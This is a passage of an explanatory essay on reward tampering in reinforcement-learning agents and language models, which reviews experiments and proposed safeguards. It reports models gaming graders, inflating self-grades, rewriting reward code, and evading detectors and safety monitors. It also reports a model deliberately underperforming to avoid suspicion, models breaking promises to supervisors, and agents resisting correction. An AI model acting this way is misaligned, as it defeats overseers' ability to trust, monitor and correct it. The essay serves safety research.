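The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward shown by the blocks ever differed from the true reward by more than 10. The agent in the bottom row had no reason to touch the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably came from bumping into them by accident. At that rate, an agent has less than a 5% chance of getting through 50 episodes without a collision, so a learning agent would soon find out what the blocks did.

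For the penalty, Uesato and colleagues trained a separate network to detect tampering and ended the episode whenever it put the probability of tampering above 50%. The network had worked well on an agent that never trained against it, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent trained with the penalty eventually learned to tamper in ways the network missed, and it tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

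Two other agents learned only from approval of their next action and ignored later rewards. They tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes, and only when the blocks lay on their way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the agents' disregard for later rewards, which leaves them no reason to seek a chance to tamper.

The agent in the top row closely resembles a rat in a lever box. It discovered tampering by exploring, received reward each time it tampered, and gave up nearly all its apples to keep doing so. As with the rat, the experimenters had put the means within easy reach. Metoyer's agents also learned to press a button that reset their internal needs.

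### A drug-like reward in the game of Snake

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) started from Redish's model of addiction and looked for similar behavior in agents playing Snake. The player steers a snake around a grid, and the snake grows as it eats. The game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed was worth 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. The researchers added a "drug" that was worth more points but made the snake grow faster, which made it harder to steer.

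Behzadan and colleagues trained agents on three versions of the game. The drug did nothing in the first, gave 30 points and added four cells in the second, and gave 120 points and added eight cells in the third. The agents in the first version scored highest. The others ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that these agents may simply have settled on a mediocre strategy, which more exploration could fix.

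The experiment also didn't test the paper's theory. Behzadan and colleagues derived a condition that should guarantee addictive behaviour:

(k − 1) / γ > n² − L,

where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of the seed's, γ is the discount factor, n is the width of the grid and L is the snake's starting length. They chose k = 6 for the third version to satisfy it. But with γ = 0.9, a grid eight cells wide and a snake four cells long, the left side is about 5.6 and the right side is 60. Satisfying the condition would take a k above 55. A second condition requires the drug to add more than k cells, so a single dose would nearly fill the 64-cell board. Addictive behaviour could still appear when the first condition fails, because the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but these results are weak evidence that it did.

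Unlike the drug in Redish's model, this drug is an ordinary reward that the agent can learn to expect. The agents also did not tamper with anything, since they ate what the designers rewarded them for eating.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave language models direct control of their reward. They first proved a lemma about when manipulation beats honest work. The lemma assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one action is always available and always brings a reward of 1, and that honest work brings an average reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.

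An agent that always manipulates then collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which comes to 1/(1 − γ). If it works honestly for one step and manipulates from then on, it gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0.

If γ is 0.9 and honest work earns 0.8, for example, the totals are 10 and 9.8. Manipulation earns more at every discount factor, even for an agent that considers only the next step. Ring and Orseau's agent needed to be fairly sure that it had a delusion box, but this agent doesn't need such confidence because the lemma assumes that manipulation always works. The lemma identifies the best policy but doesn't establish whether training will find it.

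To see whether it would, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- In the *control* condition, the model answered and received a reward based on the correct answer or a reference summary.
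- In the *honest* condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the *self-grade* condition, its own grade was the reward.

In the self-grade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The control score is also low because the measure counts how many words a summary shares with the reference, and a good summary can use different words.

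Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so more than half of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence that the models showed without being rewarded for it. For film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When it wasn't, inflation was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

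Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and manipulation as separate sources of reward that add together. But correct answers earned no reward in this condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and training didn't destroy the skill.

These models had to produce a grade in every round, and training directly reinforced high grades, with reward present throughout, so they didn't have to discover a hidden weakness. The result shows that training will reinforce this kind of manipulation when it increases reward. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would search for a way to control its reward.

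### From easy exploits to reward code

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 test by Denison and colleagues of whether language models that had learned easier exploits would go on to tamper with their reward. Denison's team trained the models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In a new task, the models rewrote the code for their own reward without having been trained to do so, but less than 1% of the time. Training them to be harmless, or not to game the earlier tasks, didn't eliminate the behaviour.

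The models had generalised from one kind of cheating to another. According to *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the reward files that the models edited were not used in their actual training, so editing them brought no reward, although reward had shaped the models earlier.

Uuk and colleagues rate this evidence "weakly plausible", their label for positive findings with significant limitations. They object mainly that the training sequence was artificial, so models might never acquire the behaviour in ordinary training.

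In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model that could edit its evaluator during training learned to replace the tests of its code with ones that always passed. Reward directly reinforced this tampering. The paper presents the experiment as a laboratory set-up, since developers can more easily deny a model permission to edit its tests.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in environments like those the company uses for real training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse in unrelated situations. They explain that such models come to treat approval from the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, as separate from doing the task.

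OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that some of the Anthropic study's tests found no misaligned behaviour in versions of o3 from before safety training. Successful reward hacking had been very rare in that stretch of o3's training. This fits the idea that the hacking itself causes the wider misalignment, although the two companies' models differ in many other ways.

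Anthropic researchers later ran a much larger experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run in which the developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to hack its tasks and then did worse things in simulated tests. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, attacked computer systems to steal an answer key, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Its written reasoning showed a strong drive to satisfy the grader or get a high score. Before the training on hackable tasks, the model never carried out unauthorised attacks, so that training is the likely cause.

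This answers part of Uuk and colleagues' objection, because the environments came from real training. But the researchers chose them for their weaknesses, so we can't tell from the experiment how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

Hacker-Opus also differed from the agents that theorists describe, such as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner and Cohen's agent, which both protect their future reward. Hacker-Opus went to great lengths to score well on a task, but Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task. It appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no rewarding way to misbehave.

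### Models that work for the grader

A model doesn't need to reach its reward code to aim at the reward. It can work out what the grader checks and supply that. Højmark and colleagues collect several reports of this from 2026:

- Early in its training, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored its answers accordingly. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, its internal activity showed signs that it was tracking a grader it never mentioned.
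- In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.
- Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
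- The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

The Fable result is the most informative because the researchers intervened instead of only observing. If thinking about the grader had not helped the model earn reward, suppressing it should have changed the reward little. However, interfering with a model's internal activity can make it worse at its tasks in general, which would lower the reward too.

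Good work usually satisfies both the grader and the developers' intentions, so it is hard to tell which one guides a model's behavior. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing models' beliefs. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other version swapped these preferences.

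Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested two versions of o3, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late. Neither had any safety training. The table gives the share of promises the models broke.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
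| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. The late version had already broken about 87% of its promises before it read any documents, so the striking change is the fall to 9% when it believed that honesty would score well.

This counts somewhat against Turner's doubt that ordinary training would make an agent reliably put reward first. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually left the task unfinished, even though, according to the documents, the leadership wanted it done. But all the documents contained long discussions of honesty, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that this made both versions more honest.

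A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, o3 followed the grader's preference more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

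Neither version of o3 received any reward during these tests. Training had given both versions a tendency to do what a grader would reward, and they acted on it when they believed they knew what the grader wanted.

### After training ends

A language model's answers receive scores during reinforcement learning. After release, developers usually stop scoring its answers and leave the model unchanged while people use it. If a deployed model still tries to please a grader, that habit from training therefore neither strengthens nor fades, whereas a rat at a lever gets current when it presses and keeps learning from the result.

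A deployed model with fixed weights that finds a way to raise some score won't make a habit of it, because nothing reinforces the discovery. But it can't unlearn a habit that is no longer rewarded. Olds's first lever-pressing rat soon stopped pressing once the current was off, whereas a language model could go on catering to an imaginary grader in every conversation until someone retrained it.

The separation isn't complete, because developers learn from what models do after release. OpenAI points out that they turn misbehaviour they catch in deployment into new tests and try to improve the model's scores on them. A model that hides its misbehaviour from monitors could do better in this process than one that doesn't.

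OpenAI found confirmed cases of models reasoning about graders and oversight in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. These rates are very low, but they include only reasoning that the models wrote down.

In one test where o3 could falsify a log, the share of samples with written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% late in reinforcement learning to 2.7% in the released model. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

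It is also unclear how a model that tries to please graders will behave when it sees none. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* warns that a model may behave well because it has learned that graders want this, and that what it learned may not carry over to deployment. More reassuringly, Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests without a clear grader. But a user's request can easily resemble a graded task, especially in programming, where the model may find tests alongside the code.

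Released models sometimes cheat when no training reward is at stake. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed its use of the program in its final answer. When Hoang added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five games.

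Five games is a small sample, but if the definition had only halved the model's use of the chess program, the chance of five games without it would have been one in 32. Some apparent cheating may therefore come from unclear rules. Using the program also isn't reward tampering, because it doesn't change how the game is scored.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight coding models on 20 tasks and found that more of them tended to try to cheat on harder tasks. That fits Ring and Orseau's formula, since honest work on a hard task earns less reward. The paper also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the reward hacking problems that users had reported earlier. The reports of Opus 4.8 second-guessing its grader concern its training, so they don't contradict this conclusion.

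Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, likewise reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic has been more cautious about the trend, saying in its assessment of cybersecurity incidents that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had failed to reveal how severe the misalignment was.

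Tests of this size can also miss rare behaviour. In 127 attempts at eight hardened tasks in *Signed RL Environments* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that a grader would reward, so frequent cheating on those tasks is very unlikely. But a model that cheats in 1% of attempts would still have about a 28% chance of not cheating in any of 127, and Denison and colleagues' models rewrote their reward code in less than 1% of attempts.

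## Which limits could be built into an artificial agent?

Tests can only catch tampering after training has produced it. A designer might prefer to build in a limit from the start, and the animal experiments suggest some. Hunger and the work required for each stimulation both affected how much animals stimulated themselves, and rats could stimulate their reward circuits directly only after a surgeon had implanted electrodes. Researchers have also proposed limits that change what the agent tries to maximise.

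### A reward that runs out

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as the relief of a need. Each internal variable, such as blood glucose or body temperature, has a set point. The *drive*, D, measures how far the animal's state lies from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is the fall in drive that it causes:

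reward = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose an animal is 10 units short of its glucose set point. Its drive is its distance from that point, and the reward for a meal is the amount by which the meal reduces the drive. A meal of 6 units gives a reward of 6, and a second meal of 4 gives 4. A third meal of 5 overshoots the set point and gives −5. The total is 5, which is the drive at the start (10) minus the drive at the end (5). The steps in between always cancel out, so the total reward can never exceed 10, however long the animal keeps eating. Hunger that returns between meals doesn't raise this cap, because the growing drive counts as negative reward.

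Without discounting, an animal that nearly starved before it ate would earn the same total reward as one that ate at once. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when later rewards are discounted, the behaviour that maximises total discounted reward also keeps the animal closest to its set points, with early deviations counting most.

The weak point is how the brain measures relief. Digestion takes time, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates the value of food from its taste and smell. Saccharin can make this estimate too high because it tastes nutritious but has no calories. In an older experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach, even though both satisfied their thirst equally well.

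To explain overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus, T, for very tasty food, which the animal receives regardless of hunger. Their simulated agents then settled above the set point, where the penalty for overshooting balanced the bonus. In the same formula, a burst from an electrode would give the bonus without any food, so no penalty would build up to balance it, and 1,000 bursts would give a total reward of 1,000 × T. A homeostatic reward is therefore capped only if the agent cannot get reward without changing the need.

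### Agents that could reset their needs

Researchers have since given rewards of this kind to agents with deep neural networks. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, for example, uses them to simulate feeding. The needs of such an agent are numbers in a program, so the agent might lower them without doing anything useful. Metoyer tested whether the cap makes this harmless. If an agent can earn only a fixed amount of reward by resetting its needs, doing so shouldn't be worth giving up the task.

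His agents played two small grid games. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to unlock a door and pick up a ball. The reward for finishing is between 0.1 and 1, depending on how long the agent takes.

Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew at every step. The drive was the sum of the squares of the needs, so it started each episode at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, which is also the most reward an agent could get from relieving its needs.

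In some runs, an action that normally did nothing reset all three needs to zero. Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In DoorKey he also varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its learning signal, a common option.

| Game and setting | Agents that solved it without the reset | With the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, slow needs, rescaling on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
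| DoorKey, slow needs, rescaling off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, rescaling on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey, fast needs, rescaling off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, slow needs | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 2 of 80 agents solved the game with the reset, against 71 of 80 without it.

These agents got less reward by giving up the task than they could have by finishing it. An agent that never finishes can collect at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each game and, in every one, found a route that finished the task and yielded more than that. In DoorKey, the best routes he found used the reset once or twice and yielded at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents collected about 0.7 on the same layouts.

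The DoorKey agents didn't behave like addicts either. Their choices among the seven actions stayed close to random. A random agent would press the reset on 14% of steps. Agents with slow needs pressed it on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the rescaling, and those with fast needs on 27% or 19%. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door. Nearly all had reached the goal by chance at some point, but only seven of the 77 that found it and later failed had partly learned to reach it.

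Olds's rats learned where the current was and ran to get it, but most of these agents never learned the game. Metoyer calls the result wireheading, though his more cautious summary is that PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted how often it pressed according to how fast the needs grew.

Metoyer suggests a reason but didn't test it. A random agent would press the reset about 91 times in a full episode, which would keep its needs low and earn most of the 0.75. These frequent small rewards could obscure the rare reward for finishing. The needs themselves weren't the problem. With rescaling on, agents with no needs solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, and those with slow needs and no reset solved it in all 20. Metoyer used essentially one configuration of PPO, so a different setting, especially one that made the agents' choices less random, might have avoided the failure.

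The cap didn't prevent ordinary reward hacking either. When the needs in DoorKey grew fast enough to reach their maximum in 20 steps, nine of ten agents without a reset ended up repeatedly dropping and picking up the key. This lost them reward, because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. In KeyCorridor, only one of 80 agents still averaged more than five pick-ups per episode at the end of training, and that agent still solved the game.

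### Charging for each press

Metoyer next charged the agents for using the reset, in DoorKey with slow needs and rescaling on.

| Cost per press | Agents that solved the game | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

He had predicted that only three agents would solve the game with a penalty of 0.1 per press. A rough calculation suggests why such a small penalty was enough. When pressing carried no penalty, the agents pressed about once every 16 steps. If nothing else relieves them, three needs that start at zero grow to 16/160 = 0.1 each in that time, and the drive reaches 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. A penalty of 0.01 cancels a third of the reward from a press, while a penalty of 0.1 is more than three times that reward.

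Rats also worked less for stimulation when it required more time at the lever, but the comparison with Metoyer's agents is loose. His agents lost reward with each press, so a press could leave them worse off than doing nothing. A foot shock is a closer match, and many mice put up with shocks to get stimulation. Those mice had already had days of free stimulation, however, while Metoyer's agents faced the penalty from the first press and had no habit to break. We therefore can't tell from his results whether a penalty would work on an agent that already had a habit. The reset also gives less reward when the agent has just used it, which isn't true of an electrode.

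A penalty for tampering also has to come from a source the agent can't alter. An agent that could rewrite its whole reward function could delete the penalty too. Metoyer subtracted the penalty from the task reward, which the reset didn't affect. His program also registered every press, but a designer who doesn't know every way to tamper has to detect tampering before penalizing it. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

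### Keeping the reward out of reach

The skull keeps wires out of the brain, and most patients with stimulators depend on a doctor to change the current. Neither barrier is complete, because drugs reach the brain through the blood and one patient tampered with her device.

An artificial agent's reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer. Even an agent that can only play a game may be able to access it. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run any code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may not need such an obscure bug.

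Ordinary computer security offers some protection. Engineers can run the reward program on a separate machine, deny the agent permission to change the program's files, and check those files against a clean copy. These measures also make it less likely that an agent learning by trial and error will discover tampering by chance. But Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

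Isolation also protects only the program. The reward function still needs information about the world, and an agent can point a camera at fake diamonds even if the computer it's connected to is perfectly secure.

### Judging the future by today's reward

Everitt and colleagues look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper even if it can. One comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite all of their own code, including the reward function. He had the agent score imagined futures with the reward function it has now, an approach Everitt and colleagues call *current-reward-function optimisation*.

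Let Sₜ be the state at a future step t, and Θₜ the reward function's weights at that step. A standard agent planning at step k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps. The modified agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), using the weights from step k for every future state.

In the grid with one diamond and two rocks, suppose the weights start out correct, at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. One plan is to change the weight on rocks to +1 and push all three objects into the goal area. A standard agent scores this plan with the changed weight and gets 3 per step. The modified agent scores it with the original weights and gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it leaves the weights alone and pushes in only the diamond.

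Whether such an agent resists correction depends on how it predicts its own future behaviour. Suppose the weights are wrong at first and reward collecting rocks. One version of the agent predicts that a correction would make it stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user. Another version plans as if its current weights would always guide its actions, even if someone changes them. It therefore expects no loss from passing the user. The user corrects the weights, and the agent then collects diamonds as intended.

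The second version accepts correction only because its plans assume something false about itself. It may push rocks into the goal area and then have to remove them after a correction. It also has no reason to protect its weights from accidental damage or to seek out a user who could correct them.

Both versions depend on the reward function being private. If other agents could read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them it would cooperate. Everitt and colleagues derive these results from causal diagrams and toy examples, and they say the next step is to turn the designs into practical algorithms and test them.

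People sometimes behave like the first version. Someone who refuses a drug because it would change what they care about is judging the future by their present values. People also resist others' attempts to change their values. The second version has no obvious biological counterpart.

Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that treats corrections as evidence about what the user wants. If it trusts the user, it goes to them as soon as possible. However, its designer has to specify how corrections relate to the user's wishes. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also value the information so highly that it forcefully interrogates the user.

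### Calculating utility from a model of the world

An agent that uses its current reward function can still fool itself, because that function would count a fake diamond too. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world from all its actions and observations, then calculate its utility from that model. He illustrated the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Because he cared about the dogs themselves, he would avoid any delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were.

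He worked through an example with three on/off variables. The agent can see only two of them, and it earns 1 whenever its own setting matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, which gives it a simple delusion box. The variables follow a regular pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value.

An agent that used the box would gradually lose track of the pattern. After 70 steps, the chance of at least one disruption is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%. The agent would guess the third variable less accurately and earn less, so it leaves the box alone. Without the random disruptions, it could learn the pattern once and, as Hibbard acknowledges, would then have no reason to keep its view clear.

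He demonstrated the idea with examples but did not prove it for agents in general. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) showed that basing utility on the state of the world does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some utility functions directly favour it. One example is a function that values having the delusion box switched on.

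The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model of the environment. If the function returns 1 when "John Smith is healthy", the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and his health, and it may find nothing or choose the wrong thing. In his later book, Hibbard accepts that errors in the model will cause errors in the utility, but points out that a bad model can also cause serious failures less subtle than wireheading.

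Rewarding an agent according to its beliefs has a further problem, according to Everitt and colleagues: retraining the agent's model can change how it represents those beliefs. One version of the model might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first format would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may resist retraining. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent plan as if its present model would never change, which they note can be combined with current-reward-function optimisation.

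Hibbard also proves that, under certain assumptions, his agents won't choose to modify their own utility functions. That protects a good utility function, but an agent with a bad one might try to stop people from correcting it.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

In the room with the movable blocks, the simpler approval agents that Uesato and colleagues tested still tampered sometimes, because an agent that moved the blocks could raise the rating of the action it had just taken. To prevent this, they designed a *decoupled approval* agent, which picks two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

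Suppose an agent chooses between working, which the supervisor rates 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor rates 0. Pressing adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, it receives these average ratings:

| What the agent learns from | Rating for working | Rating for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The action it took | 1 | 10 |
| A separately chosen action | 6 | 5 |
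| The same, if the button raises only ratings of pressing | 1 | 5 |

In the middle row, pressing inflates both ratings by 5 on average, so working keeps its lead of 1 and training strengthens it.

Decoupling cut tampering from 18% to 6% of episodes in one type of agent and from 26% to 12% in the other. The 6% matches the rate for agents that received their reward directly. Both types also collected slightly more true reward than before.

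The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness. The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real situations. They suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely chooses actions that raise their own rating. In the example, working would again rank above pressing if the agent pressed less than 10% of the time.

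The method also needs a supervisor who can accurately rate actions that the agent hasn't taken. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, and the agents needed roughly 100 million steps. Few people could supply that much feedback, let alone accurately.

Decoupled approval has no close biological counterpart, because the current in a self-stimulation experiment rewards whatever the animal has just done. An agent trained with decoupled approval doesn't learn from later rewards, so training gives it no reason to avoid a future correction.

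### Learning only from the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also combined approval with a short horizon, but without decoupling. Their agent learns only from the immediate reward for an action and an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. In symbols, it maximises

r(immediate) + r(approval),

where ordinary reinforcement learning would add up all the rewards that follow. The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only because the overseer approves of each step in advance.

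One test of MONA used a grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. Blocking the camera would have increased reward only later, and the overseer's estimates added no reward for it.

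In another test, a language model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide whether to approve them. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and they penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and cast doubt on those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model didn't do this, and it scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

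In the third experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were easy to pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. Training therefore gives it no reason to avoid a later correction. But it has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer about what an action will do. They also warn that a model could acquire a motive to tamper from something other than MONA training.

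MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. The programming model, for example, could have written code that listed the expected answers. A rat at a lever gets the current as soon as it presses, so a short horizon would make it no less likely to press. Mice that stop working when the light comes a few seconds late already seem to have a short horizon. MONA's use of approval has a closer parallel in people, who learn to avoid many dangers from warnings, without experiencing the consequences.

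The overseer must also judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model went on to make, the agent learned to write summaries that influenced those decisions, and the hints about nationality came back.

This restriction prevents an agent from learning a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a mistake. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it.

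In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and developers couldn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to hide its misbehaviour. Their advice predates the 2026 reports of models tailoring their work to graders.
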